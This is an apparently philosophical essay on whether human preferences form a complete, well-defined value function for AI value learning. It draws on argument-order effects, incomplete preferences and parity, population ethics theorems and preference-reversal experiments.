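Suppose Anna has no view about copied minds and only two arguments affect her. In the family argument, she imagines that someone switches off one copy and the people who loved it grieve. In the warehouse argument, she imagines a thousand computers running one mind through identical experiences, and the other 999 seem to add nothing to the first.

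If Anna hears the family argument first, she concludes that every copy matters, and she answers the warehouse argument by saying that the warehouse contains a thousand people who happen to be alike. If she hears the warehouse argument first, she concludes that repeating a life adds nothing, and she answers the family argument by saying that the mourners are mistaken, since the life they value is still going on. Hearing the arguments again doesn't change her mind in either case. The order of the arguments therefore determines whether she counts every copy or only distinct minds, even though she has the same information either way.

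| Outcome (each life has a wellbeing of 10) | Family argument first | Warehouse argument first | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two friends | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 600 different people | 6,000 | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| 1,200 different people | 12,000 | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| One person and 999 exact copies | 10,000 | 10 | 5,005 |

We could define Anna's value function by fixing the order in which she hears the arguments. This gives one function that covers all four outcomes, but someone has to choose the order, and that choice determines whether the copies are better or worse than the 600 different people. In real life there would be many more orders to choose from, since twenty arguments can be arranged in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways. In Christiano's definition the choice is implicit, because the simulated environment affects which arguments the person hears first.

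We could instead keep only the comparisons on which all orders agree. Yudkowsky leaned towards something like this, suggesting that an AI should combine all the possible paths and look for coherence among them. For Anna, every order puts the 1,200 different people above the other three outcomes and the 600 above the two friends. But the orders disagree about how the copies compare with the 600 and with the two friends, so those comparisons are left undecided. With more arguments, a single unusual order could remove a comparison on which all the others agreed. We also have to decide what counts as an argument. Another commenter asked Yudkowsky whether hitting someone with an iron rod would count.

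Requiring only a large majority of orders to agree creates another problem. Suppose three orders lead to the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, from best to worst. A then ranks above B under two-thirds of the orders, B above C under two-thirds, and C above A under two-thirds, so there is no best option. With twenty options, the same kind of cycle can occur even if we require 95% of the orders to agree.

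Averaging the scores, as in the last column, gives a complete function and ranks the copies below the 600 different people. It does this by counting each extra copy as half a person, which Anna would reject no matter which argument she heard first. The ranking also depends on how the two orders are weighted, and the copies would rank above the 600 different people if the family-first order had more than about 60% of the weight.

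Averages also depend on each function's scale. Doubling all the family-first scores doesn't change how that function ranks anything, but it raises the average for the copies to 10,005 and for the 600 to 9,000, which reverses their ranking. This example has a natural scale because both functions give the same scores to every outcome without copies. The scale couldn't be fixed this way if the order of the arguments had also changed Anna's views about ordinary lives.

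### Knowing what every life is like

The ideal-adviser accounts face a related problem even without persuasive arguments. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), David Sobel considers how an adviser could learn what it is like to live different lives. One might be the life of an Amish person who knows no other way to live. Someone who already knows other ways can't experience that life as the Amish person does.

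The adviser could try the lives one at a time, but each life might affect how the next one seemed. Forgetting each life before starting the next would prevent this. The adviser would eventually have to remember them all at once, though, and it isn't obvious that a person who did would judge well.

Connie Rosati argues in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) that the traits needed to appreciate one life may prevent someone from appreciating another. A person's character might have to change a great deal before they could appreciate every life available to them. It is then unclear why the preferences of someone so different should determine what is good for the original person.

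Defenders of these accounts can reply that an adviser often needs only a little more information. Any sensible adviser who knew Lonnie was dehydrated would tell him not to drink the milk. The reply is much weaker when someone is choosing between a convent and a career on the stage, because an adviser shaped by convent life and one shaped by the stage might both know all the ordinary facts and still disagree.

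The philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This being wants a world full of tiny, intricate machines that compute something Carlsmith can't understand, and insists that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. If its preferences define what is valuable for him, he has no separate standard for judging whether it has discovered something wonderful or lost touch with everything he cares about.

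### Who chooses the procedure

Carlsmith's broader objection is that choosing a process of reflection requires value judgements. He considers three places from which the choice might come.

One process of reflection might be the right one regardless of what the person thinks of it. Reflection with full information is the best candidate, because the person isn't missing any fact. But the facts don't determine how much weight Anna should give to a simple principle that conflicts with her intuitions, or whether she should reflect calmly or with strong feeling. We also can't choose a process by whether it has led to true answers, as we can in a science, because here an answer is supposed to be correct because the process produces it.

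The choice might instead come from Anna's present views about how to reflect. She may be as undecided about these as she is about copied minds. Treating them as final would also mean she can't be mistaken about them, although people sometimes reject a method after seeing where it leads. Her social surroundings may have shaped these views too. A commenter on *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart* worries that status games influence people's moral views and can make them want to protect those views from further reflection.

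The remaining possibility is to use the process that Anna would choose after reflection. This is circular unless we specify the kind of reflection. We could require a process that she would approve of after going through it, but brainwashing could pass that test if it made her approve of being brainwashed.

Yudkowsky recognised the circularity and told another commenter on the calculator essay that one can't define a person's extrapolated values as whatever those values say they should be, because such a definition either never finishes or allows any result. He makes a similar point about fairness in *By Which It May Be Judged* (2012). Three people find a pie, and one of them proposes that a fair division takes everyone's ideas of fairness equally into account. If "fair" meant only "what everyone thinks is fair", there would be nothing for anyone to have an idea about. At least one person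 must first have an idea of fairness that doesn't depend on the others' ideas, such as equal shares.

An independent starting point doesn't settle which changes are improvements. Ord asked what we should say if a person approves of a change to their values and, once changed, would approve of a further change, but condemns the final result by their present values. Yudkowsky called this progress, observing that parts of our civilisation might horrify the ancient Greeks. But a person who gradually became cruel could also approve of each step, so distinguishing progress from corruption takes more than this approval.

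In his 2004 paper, Yudkowsky accepts that programmers must choose where to start and that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." He hopes the initial process could be used to find a better one. Different reasonable starting points might lead to different final processes, each best by its own standards, and he is content with any of them as long as people end up with a good world. This gives up the demand that the target be a single function, though it may be a sensible attitude for someone building an AI. Two teams could start from equally good definitions and, without either making a mistake, build AIs that rank some outcomes differently.

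Carlsmith still finds some use for idealisation. He expects hardly any plausible idealised version of himself to want to spend its resources on eating bricks or torturing cats, so he can regard those as mistakes without choosing among the versions. Where the versions disagree, he thinks that a person has to decide which to trust, and that this decision partly creates the person's values. A learner might be able to predict what Anna would decide about copied minds after each possible course of reflection, but it couldn't work out from those predictions which course she should follow.

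## Whether preferences cover every pair of outcomes

Anna may never settle how a thousand copies of one mind compare with 600 different people. If she doesn't, her preferences have a gap, because she neither prefers one outcome nor regards the two as equally good. Economists have shown that a utility function can represent preferences only if they meet certain conditions, one of which rules out such gaps.

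### From preferences to numbers

In 1947, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern stated four conditions on a person's preferences among options that include lotteries, which give each of several outcomes a fixed probability.

1. *Completeness.* Given any two options, the person prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
2. *Transitivity.* If they like A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then they like A at least as much as C.
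3. *Continuity.* If they prefer A to B and B to C, then some lottery between A and C is exactly as good to them as B.
4. *Independence.* If they prefer A to B, they also prefer a 30% chance of A to a 30% chance of B when the other 70% is the same in both cases. The same holds for any other percentage above zero.

They proved that anyone who meets these conditions ranks options by expected utility. That is, some function u gives each outcome a number, and the person prefers the option with the higher probability-weighted average of these numbers.

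We can work out such a function for Anna's three Saturdays. She likes the hill walk best and the evening at home least, so we give the walk 4 and the evening 0. We then offer her a gamble in which she gets either the walk or the evening at home, and ask what chance of the walk would make the gamble exactly as good to her as a definite picnic. If she says 50%, the picnic gets 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 0 = 2.

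We chose the 4 and the 0 ourselves. If we had started with 100 and 20, the picnic would have scored 60, and the new numbers would represent the same preferences. Under the theorem, those two numbers are all we can choose. Squaring the original scores, for example, gives 16, 4 and 0, which keeps the three Saturdays in the same order. But the 50% lottery would then be worth 8 and the picnic only 4, although Anna told us they were equally good.

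The function summarises Anna's preferences, so no part of her brain has to store a 2 for the picnic. We can't use the function to explain her preferences or to fill in one that she lacks. The theorem also doesn't show that anyone's preferences meet the four conditions. For an ambitious value learner to find one function covering every outcome, something about Anna must determine how she ranks whole futures that she has never compared.

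### Definite preferences without a suitable function

Some preferences cover every pair of outcomes, yet no utility function can represent them. Gérard Debreu gave an example in 1954. Each outcome is a pair of real numbers (x, y), and the person prefers the outcome with the larger x, however small the difference. They use y only to break ties, just as the second letter affects the order of two words in a dictionary only when their first letters match.

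This ranking is complete and transitive. To see why no function represents it, suppose that some function u did:

1. For each x, the person prefers (x, 1) to (x, 0), so u(x, 1) is greater than u(x, 0). Between any two different real numbers there is a fraction, so we can pick one between these two.
2. If x′ is greater than x, the person prefers (x′, 0) to (x, 1). The fraction for x′ is therefore greater than the fraction for x.
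3. Every real number x now has a fraction of its own. But we can put all fractions in a single list, and Cantor proved that we can't do this for the real numbers. So u can't exist.

The example requires infinitely many options. If there are only finitely many outcomes, as with our 300 yes-or-no features, we can represent any complete and transitive ranking by numbering the outcomes from worst to best. But the problem returns when the options include lotteries. Suppose someone would like an extra dollar but wouldn't accept any risk of death, however small, to get it. These preferences violate the continuity condition, so no expected utility function represents them. Few people have such preferences, since most accept the small risk of crossing a road to buy a newspaper. A learner could still represent them by recording two numbers for each option and comparing the second only when the first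 are equal.

Reinforcement learning adds another restriction. Its usual reward functions are Markov, meaning that the reward depends only on the current state and action, and perhaps the next state. Abel, Dabney and colleagues proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that no such function can express certain tasks. One small example has two states and two actions, and the task is to take a different action in each state.

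In a more concrete version of the example, a robot cleans the kitchen and then the bathroom, using a red or a blue cloth in each. It must not use the same cloth twice, but either cloth may go in either room. Let a and b be the rewards for using red and blue, respectively, in the kitchen, and c and d the corresponding rewards in the bathroom.

| Kitchen | Bathroom | Acceptable? | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
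| Red | Blue | Yes | a + d |
| Blue | Red | Yes | b + c |
| Red | Red | No | a + c |
| Blue | Blue | No | b + d |

The two acceptable totals add up to a + b + c + d, and so do the two unacceptable ones. So no choice of rewards can make both acceptable plans score higher than both unacceptable ones.

The preference is clear. We can express it by scoring whole histories, or by adding a record of the first cloth to the robot's state. Abel and colleagues leave out rewards that depend on history, partly because the number of histories grows quickly with their length. Their result also applies to tasks that weren't contrived to show it. They generated random tasks in small environments, most with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting some had no Markov reward function.

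Many things people care about depend on history, such as whether someone kept a promise or whether two children took turns. Anna's value function would need to score whole histories, or states that record whatever matters about the past. Like Debreu's example, this affects what form the function should take, but it is no reason to think that her preferences are indefinite.

### A gap between two careers

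Incompleteness is more serious, because it concerns whether there is a preference to represent. The usual argument for it compares careers, as in Joseph Raz's 1986 example of someone choosing between being a lawyer and a clarinettist. Suppose that Anna is choosing between becoming a clerk and a clarinettist, and that only two things matter to her, each of which we can score.

| Career | Security | Enjoyment |
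|---|---|---|
| Clerk | 10 | 4 |
| Clarinettist | 4 | 10 |
| Clerk with a raise | 11 | 5 |

Anna doesn't think that the clerk's career is better or worse than the clarinettist's. She doesn't regard them as equally good either. If she did, any improvement to one would make it the better choice, just as she would take a ten-pound note and a penny over a ten-pound note. A raise would improve the clerk's career, because she could afford more concerts and would enjoy it more, yet Anna still wouldn't think it better than the clarinettist's.

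The philosopher Ruth Chang named this the small-improvement argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, R. Duncan Luce published a version for preferences in 1958, before Raz's example, and credited it to Howard Raiffa.

No single utility function fits what Anna thinks. To fit, it would have to give the clarinettist's career the same number as the clerk's and also the same number as the clerk's with a raise, although the raise is an improvement. A set of functions can do better. Let w be the weight on security, and let each function have the form

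u(career) = w × security + (1 − w) × enjoyment

Suppose that every weight from ¼ to ¾ is in the set. The table gives the scores for three of them.

| Career | w = ¼ | w = ½ | w = ¾ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk | 5.5 | 7 | 8.5 |
| Clarinettist | 8.5 | 7 | 5.5 |
| Clerk with a raise | 6.5 | 8 | 9.5 |

Anna ranks one career at least as high as another exactly when every function in the set does. Every function puts the clerk with a raise above the clerk without one, but some put the clarinettist above both and others put the clarinettist below both, so Anna has no ranking between the clarinettist and either clerk. She would have one if the clerk's scores rose by more than three points on both scales, because every function would then put the clerk first.

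In 1962, Robert Aumann showed that, under suitable conditions, a single utility function can respect every preference a person has, even if their preferences are incomplete. But a higher value doesn't always indicate a preference. The function with w = ½, for example, gives the clerk with a raise 8 and the clarinettist 7, although Anna has no preference between them. In 2004, Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved that if someone's preferences between lotteries meet the other conditions, with continuity in a suitable form, then some set of utility functions represents them exactly, including which pairs the person doesn't rank.

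It isn't obvious that Anna ought to fill the gap. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, many philosophers think that rationality constrains the judgements a person makes but doesn't require them to judge everything. Most decision theorists follow Richard Jeffrey in requiring something weaker than completeness, namely that the person *could* fill the gaps without breaking the other conditions. Anna could do so by adopting any of the weights in the set. Her present preferences are compatible with all of them, so a learner can't work out from those preferences which weight to adopt.

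### Four explanations of the gap

Anna's judgements may be wrong because she doesn't know enough. Suppose the right weight on security is 0.45. The clerk then scores 6.7, the clarinettist 7.3 and the clerk with a raise 7.7, so the raise puts the clerk ahead even though Anna can't tell. Some philosophers add that the logic of comparative words requires one of any two things to be at least as good as the other.

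Ignorance is a plausible explanation for the gap in Anna's preferences if she has never tried either job. It is less plausible if the gap remains after she has done both for years and talked to everyone she can. The introduction to Andersson and Herlitz's *Value Incommensurability* (2022) argues that further study and expert advice don't help in cases like these. Someone who favors the ignorance explanation can still say that the missing fact is about value itself, but then we need some reason to believe in a fact that no ordinary information would reveal.

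Raz concluded that such options are incomparable, meaning that nothing positive can be said about how they compare. He also thought that some relationships depend on incomparability. Most people would be indignant if someone offered them money to leave their spouse for a month. In Raz's view, they needn't think that companionship is worth more than the money, which would imply that anyone who took the money was acting against reason. They refuse to compare the two, and he thought anyone willing to compare them was incapable of that kind of companionship. Chang objects that this makes incomparability depend on which social conventions a person takes part in. That might be acceptable for value learning, which aims to find out what matters to a particular person.

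Chang (2002) argues instead, in *The possibility of parity*, that two things can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. She compares Mozart with Michelangelo for creativity. Neither seems more creative, and their achievements are too different to be exactly equal. She then imagines a series of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo, each slightly worse than the one before, and ends with someone who is comparable with Mozart because he is clearly less creative. Chang thinks that a small change in one respect can't turn comparable things into incomparable ones, so she works back along the series and concludes that Mozart is comparable with Michelangelo.

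Chang's argument resembles the puzzle in which removing one grain never seems to stop a heap from being a heap. Elson (2014) argues in *Heaps and Chains* that it works only because "is comparable with" is vague. Someone who believes in incomparability can also deny that small changes never affect whether two options are comparable. In our model of Anna's careers, the clerk becomes comparable with the clarinettist once the clerk's scores rise or fall by three points.

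John Broome thinks vagueness explains the gap without a fourth relation. In his chapter of the volume edited by Andersson and Herlitz, he compares "better" with "redder". In a range of colours from pure red to bluish purple, some are definitely redder than a given reddish orange, some definitely aren't, and others are borderline. We can make "redder" precise in several ways, which Broome calls sharpenings, and a statement is definitely true if it is true under all of them. For Anna, each weight on security is a sharpening of "better". Under every weight, the clerk's career is better than the clarinettist's, worse than it, or equally good. So it is definitely true that one of the three relations holds, but no particular one definitely holds.

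Broome once supported this view with the general principle that if X is definitely not better than Y, but it isn't definite that Y is not better than X, then Y is definitely better than X. Luke Elson found a counterexample. For holidays, he prefers any large country to any country that isn't large, and size makes no other difference. China is definitely large, Ireland definitely isn't, and France is borderline. Ireland is definitely not better than France, but it isn't definite that France is not better than Ireland. The principle therefore implies that France is definitely better than Ireland, which requires France to be definitely large. Comparing France with China in the same way implies that France is definitely not large. Broome now accepts that the principle has exceptions, although he thinks it may hold in common cases.

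He puts more weight on a puzzle about choosing twice. Suppose Anna turns down the job of clerk with a raise to become a clarinettist. A year later, she gives up the clarinet to become a clerk without the raise. Each choice seems permissible, yet she ends up with a worse job than one she turned down. If the gap is vagueness, we can explain what went wrong. Her first choice was a mistake under weights above ½, her second was a mistake under weights below 5/12, and both were mistakes under the weights in between. So she definitely made a mistake, even if it is indeterminate which choice was mistaken.

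Chang replies, in the same volume, that Anna may not have made a mistake. People sometimes change direction even though they lose something by it, and Chang thinks rationality allows this in hard choices. She also argues that we can settle a vague question by decree. If it is vague whether a man is bald, we can decide to call him bald. But if a teacher can't tell which of two very different finger paintings is more beautiful, picking one arbitrarily leaves the question open. This is a good objection to treating the gap as loose wording. Broome's puzzle is less decisive against her, because it relies on the judgement that Anna must have gone wrong, which Chang rejects.

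| Explanation | How the clerk and clarinettist compare | Is there a single complete function? |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | One is better or they are equal, but Anna can't tell which | Yes, if the other conditions hold |
| Incomparability | No positive relation holds | No |
| Parity | They are on a par | No |
| Vagueness | It is indeterminate which usual relation holds | There is one for each sharpening, and none is definitely the right one |

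A single function can't represent parity, because any two numbers are either equal or one is higher. *Incommensurability and Vagueness* makes the same point about incommensurable items in general, since numbers can't represent even their order. Giving each option a range of numbers doesn't solve the problem. Chang argues in *Parity, interval value, and choice* that such ranges are incompatible with parity. In our example, the clerk's range is also 5.5 to 8.5 without a raise and 6.5 to 9.5 with one, and because these ranges overlap, they don't show that the raise is definitely an improvement.

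Under our three demands on a well-defined target, incomparability and parity leave no function that covers every pair of outcomes, whereas vagueness leaves too many functions. The same set of weights can represent all three kinds of gap. Even if no number gives each career's value, there may be a definite fact about how any two careers compare, such as "better" or "on a par", and a learner could be right or wrong about that fact.

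These explanations concern which career is better for Anna, but her preferences might be more complete than the ranking of what is good for her. Wlodek Rabinowicz suggests that two things are on a par when it is permissible to prefer either of them. Anna could then prefer the clarinet without making a mistake, even though it isn't better. A learner that served her preferences might therefore have a complete function to find, even if no complete function described what is good for her.

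A learner that assumes preferences are complete will misinterpret a missing one. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley observed that systems which let people say they can't choose still tried to build a complete ranking. They treated that answer either as no evidence or as a sign that the options were about equally good. In Anna's case, the second interpretation would lead the system to choose w = ½ and wrongly predict that a small raise would decide her choice.

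### Impossibility theorems about populations

Eckersley also argues from population ethics that AI systems making high-stakes decisions should not have utility functions in the strict sense. One example is a system that allocates doctors' time, and so trades some people's length of life against other people's quality of life. His argument relies on theorems by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, which show that several attractive principles about populations can't all be true. We can illustrate the simplest theorem with four populations.

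| Population | Number of people | Wellbeing of each |
|---|---|---|
| P | 100 | 100 |
| Q | 100, plus 9,900 others | 101 for the first group, 1 for the others |
| R | 10,000 | 3 |
| S | 10,000 | 4 |

Suppose that a wellbeing of 4 is very low but still positive, so that all these lives are worth living.

1. Q is not worse than P, because the original people are better off and the extra people have lives worth living.
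2. R is at least as good as Q, because everyone is equal and the average is higher (3 instead of 2).
3. S is better than R, because the same number of people are all better off.
4. P is at least as good as S, because some population with excellent lives is at least as good as any population, however large, whose lives are barely worth living. We can suppose that P is such a population.

From the last three, it follows that P is better than Q, which contradicts the first.

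Eckersley suggests treating these conflicts as uncertainty, for example by using a partial order, in which some pairs of populations have no ranking. He proves that at least two of the principles must then be weakened, so that populations they would otherwise rank are incomparable. If only one comparison were missing, the others would imply it by transitivity.

The contradiction above doesn't depend on completeness, however. Someone who leaves some populations unranked still has to weaken or reject at least one of the four principles, and someone who gives up a principle can still have a complete value function. For example, the per-head function from our discussion of copied minds ranks all four populations, giving P 10,000, Q 20,000, R 30,000 and S 40,000. It violates the fourth principle and implies the "repugnant conclusion", that for any population of very happy people, some much larger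 population with lives barely worth living is better. So the theorem shows that the principles conflict, but leaves open whether Anna has a complete value function that violates one of them.

Eckersley considers giving up one of the four principles, but thinks it would be irresponsible for engineers to choose which one while people disagree so much. This is a reasonable argument about what to build. His other proposal even allows for a correct complete ranking that nobody knows. The system would assign probabilities to different rankings, each of which must violate at least one principle. The probabilities of violating each principle must therefore add up to at least 100%, so at least one is 25% or more.

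He is right that learning from people doesn't avoid the conflict. If supervisors judge each pair of populations by whichever principle seems most compelling, their answers will form a cycle, and any complete ranking the system learns will contradict some of those answers.

### Many values and a single scale

Another argument against utility functions draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure. In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) concludes that, if Berlin is right, no consistent utility function can represent human values completely. A utility function puts all outcomes in a single order, and Spizzirri takes Berlin's view to imply that no such order exists. On this view, we can't solve the problem by discovering the correct weights, because "there is no right weighting to know".

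The argument is incomplete, because someone with several values can still have a definite view about every trade-off between them, and therefore a complete ranking. If Anna always gave security a weight of 0.45, she would care about security and enjoyment separately and still rank every career. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that pluralism alone doesn't entail incommensurability. Lacking a common unit isn't enough either, because someone may know that one breakfast is better than another without being able to say by how much. The conclusion requires the stronger claim that some pairs of outcomes have no ranking at all, and supporting that claim takes cases such as the two careers.

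If there are such cases, Spizzirri is right that a single complete function misrepresents them. He accepts that engineers can represent plural values by keeping every option that no other option beats on all the objectives. But he says this only postpones the problem, because the system must eventually act. It then has to weigh the values against each other, ask a person every time, or pick arbitrarily, which he regards as giving up the claim to be aligned.

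Picking arbitrarily is less damaging than he suggests. If neither career is worse for Anna, a system that helps her into either one hasn't acted against her values. It also hasn't assumed a common scale, just as Anna wouldn't if she tossed a coin. The economist Amartya Sen distinguishes choosing an option that is at least as good as every alternative from choosing one that is merely not worse than any of them. Only the first requires a ranking. Broome's puzzle shows that a series of choices of the second kind can still go badly, so a system that chooses with a set of functions needs some way to keep its choices consistent.

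Spizzirri's criticism of assistance games is more persuasive. In these designs, the system assumes that a person has a utility function and tries to learn which one through interaction. It might start by assigning probability to every weight from ¼ to ¾, then use evidence from Anna to narrow the range. If her gap is real, the full range is already the correct answer, and a system that became confident that the weight was 0.45 would be wrong.

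### Questions that may have no answer

The AI researcher Richard Ngo makes a broader case, which he calls moral indefinability. He thinks no ethical theory gives acceptable answers to every moral dilemma while also being as simple, precise and free of arbitrary choices as we would like. Moral intuitions evolved to help people live together in small groups, and different selection pressures shaped different intuitions. He therefore sees no reason to expect principles based on them to give consistent answers about outcomes on a much larger scale. For example, many people think that killing children is terrible but not having children is fine, yet they also think human extinction would be terrible even if it happened only because people stopped having children.

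He also argues from the vagueness of concepts. We know roughly what a table is, but there is no exact boundary between tables, desks and flat rocks on stilts. The same is true of "alive" as applied to viruses or embryos, and probably of mental states that matter morally, such as contentment. If a moral question depends on one of these concepts, it may have no settled answer in an unfamiliar case.

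These arguments support different conclusions. The first is mainly about *theories*. Ngo says that if moral claims are like tastes, moral indefinability is like the claim that no principled theory specifies exactly which foods he enjoys. But there can still be a fact about whether he enjoys each food, and he can find out by tasting it. A person's values might similarly cover every case without following any tidy principle, just as a function can pair every input with an output without following a rule. Conflicting intuitions make this less likely, but they don't rule it out.

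The argument from concepts goes further by suggesting that in some cases there is nothing to find out. Copied minds seem to be one such case. Anna has always got the same total whether she counted heads or minds, so her concept of "one person" may not determine how many people there are when a thousand computers run the same mind. If her preference depends on that concept, no amount of learning about the computers would fill the gap in it.

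## What experiments show about ready-made preferences

It may not be surprising if Anna has no settled view about a subject as strange as copied minds, but psychologists have found similar trouble with small bets, shopping and a simple question about saving lives. The same people rank the same options differently depending on how someone asks. If people already have a value function, different ways of asking should reveal the same ranking. If they build an answer when asked, there may be nothing for a learner to find beforehand.

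### Choosing a bet and pricing it

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, used pairs of bets like this one:

- *The likely bet* gives a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1.
- *The long shot* gives a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

The two bets pay almost the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94. Participants first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play, and later named a price for each bet separately. Someone who values the likely bet more should choose it and price it higher, but many people chose the likely bet and put the higher price on the long shot.

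| Experiment | Participants | Price they named | Chose likely bet, priced long shot higher | Chose long shot, priced likely bet higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, imaginary bets | 173 | Lowest selling price | 83% | 6% |
| 2, imaginary bets | 66 | Highest buying price | 51% | 27% |
| 3, real payouts | 14 | Lowest selling price | 56% | 11% |

(Each percentage is a share of the cases in which people had made that choice.)

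In the first experiment, 127 of the 173 participants reversed every time they had chosen the likely bet. They didn't seem indifferent between the bets. They rated the strength of each preference from 1 to 4, and the average was about the same for choices they later contradicted (3.10) as for choices they didn't (3.06).

The third experiment was small, but it gave people the best chance to be consistent. They made every choice and named every price three times. Before the last round, the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers and urged them to reconsider.

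Lichtenstein and Slovic think that people set a price by starting from the amount they could win and lowering it to allow for the bet's other features, but that they have no such starting point when they choose. The second experiment, which used 49 pairs of bets, supports this. People chose the likely bet 73% of the time when the long shot had the larger possible loss, but only 34% of the time when the long shot had the smaller one. The difference in losses had no such effect on prices. The size of the prizes affected prices but not choices. If prices and choices both came from a single score for each bet, whatever raised that score should have affected both.

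In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic found the same pattern among casino patrons in Las Vegas, so the result didn't depend on using students.

Economists were suspicious, and David Grether and Charles Plott designed the experiments in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979) "to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". They thought, for example, that participants might answer carelessly without real money at stake. But among people who had chosen the likely bet, 70% of those playing for money reversed, compared with 56% of those who weren't. Researchers have since questioned whether the money made reversals more common, but it clearly didn't eliminate them.

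In 1990, Amos Tversky, Paul Slovic and Daniel Kahneman tested whether preference reversals occur because people's preferences are circular, by also offering a fixed sum of money. Suppose Anna chooses the likely bet over the long shot, but prices the likely bet at $4 and the long shot at $6. She then chooses between $5 and each bet. If she prefers the long shot to $5 and $5 to the likely bet, her preferences are circular. If she takes the $5 instead of the long shot, she has overpriced the long shot by the standard of her own choices. Only about a tenth of the reversals were circular, and roughly two-thirds came from overpricing the long shot alone. People's choices were therefore more consistent with one another than with the prices they gave.

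López-Pérez and Spiegelman (2024), in *Easier comparison of bets in evaluation does not reduce classical preference reversals*, tested whether preference reversals happen because people have forgotten the other bet by the time they name a price. One pair of bets offered a 26-in-30 chance of €9 or a 3-in-30 chance of €80. People could say they were indifferent, and their payment depended only on which bet they ranked higher, so they gained nothing by exaggerating a price. Among 96 people who kept a written record of the bets and their answers, the usual kind of reversal still occurred 19% of the time. Reversals were more common in this group than among 101 people who kept no record, so forgetting is an unlikely explanation.

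### Deaths, prices and faces

In 1981, Tversky and Kahneman asked students to imagine that a disease was expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between two programmes described by how many people each would save. Another 155 chose between the same programmes described by how many people would die.

| Description | Certain result | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 saved (72% chose this) | One-third chance that all 600 are saved, otherwise none (28%) |
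| Deaths | 400 die (22%) | One-third chance that nobody dies, otherwise all 600 do (78%) |

The effect has held up, though it seems smaller than it first looked. The Many Labs project repeated the experiment in 2014 with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples and found a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations, compared with 1.13 in the original.

David Mandel objected in 2014 that the two descriptions may not mean the same thing. Many people take "200 people will be saved" to mean *at least* 200, so it describes a better outcome to them than "400 people will die". He found that the effect disappeared when the wording said "exactly 200". Christina Chick, Valerie Reyna and Jonathan Corbin reported in 2016 that the effect persisted when they removed the ambiguity in other ways. The ambiguity may explain some of the effect, so anyone who infers values from answers has a reason to check how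 people understood the question.

An arbitrary number can also change what people will pay. In a 2003 paper, Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec asked 55 business students to write down the last two digits of their social security number as a price in dollars. The students said whether they would buy each of six products at that price, then gave the most they would pay. For a cordless keyboard, the 20% of students with the highest numbers offered $56 on average, and the 20% with the lowest offered $16. Yet more than 95% of students valued the keyboard more than a cordless trackball, and a highly rated wine more than an ordinary one. The researchers called this pattern of arbitrary prices in a sensible order "coherent arbitrariness".

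The size of this effect is doubtful. In 2012, Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis used similar methods with common goods and found only weak effects. In 2014, Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated another of the 2003 experiments, on how much people must be paid to listen to an unpleasant noise, and found a much smaller effect than the original. The evidence that anchors can move prices is fairly good, but the jump from $16 to $56 is a poor guide to the usual size of the effect.

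In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons. In three of the fifteen trials, they used sleight of hand to give people the face they had rejected. Participants noticed the swap immediately in only 13% of these trials, and in at most 26% if we count every later sign of suspicion. Some people explained their "choice" by features that only the rejected face had, such as earrings.

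In 2012 Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg used a similar trick on moral opinions, which may tell us more about values than mild preferences between strangers' faces do. They reversed the meaning of two statements in a survey after people had rated them. Of 160 participants, 69% accepted at least one reversed statement, and many argued for the opposite of what they had originally said.

In 2013, Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the experiment with faces and found that people noticed a third of the swaps. When an interviewer first guided them through a detailed description of how they had chosen, they noticed 80% of them. People therefore seem to have had more access to their reasons than the original experiment suggests, but they needed an unusual sort of interview to use it.

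Some well-known effects of this kind have not replicated consistently. In 1993, Eldar Shafir reported that people tended to choose an option with striking good and bad features over a plainer one when asked which to choose, but tended to reject the same option when asked which to reject. A preregistered replication with 1,026 people found similar effects in two of his eight problems, opposite effects in two and no effect in four. The case against ready-made preferences is strongest for bets, where experiments have kept finding reversals for half a century.

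### Built or discovered

Slovic concluded that people often construct their preferences while answering. Tversky and Richard Thaler compared the possible views of preferences to those of three baseball umpires. The first calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says they aren't anything until he calls them. Slovic's view is close to the third umpire's, and it implies that Anna's price for the long shot doesn't measure a value she already had.

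Plott argued that people do have stable preferences, but that their first answers to an unfamiliar question are impulsive and full of mistakes. On this view, which he called the discovered preference hypothesis, people find out what they want with practice, feedback and a reason to care. If he is right, a value learner should give more weight to experienced people's answers.

The best-known evidence comes from John List's 2003 experiment at a sports card show. He gave each of 148 people one of two collectable items, chosen at random, and offered to swap it for the other. Because the choice was random, about half of them should have wanted to swap. About 45% of professional dealers swapped, but only 23% of other visitors did, as if owning an item had made them like it more. The visitors who traded often behaved much like the dealers.

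List reported in 2011 that giving people extra trading experience made them readier to swap, which suggests that dealers are not just people who were never attached to their possessions. Practice reduces preference reversals too. Collins and James (2015) note that reversals survived Grether and Plott's changes to the method but that Grether later made them less common. He did this with James Cox in *The preference reversal phenomenon* (Grether and Cox, 1996), which examined payment, repetition and feedback both inside and outside markets.

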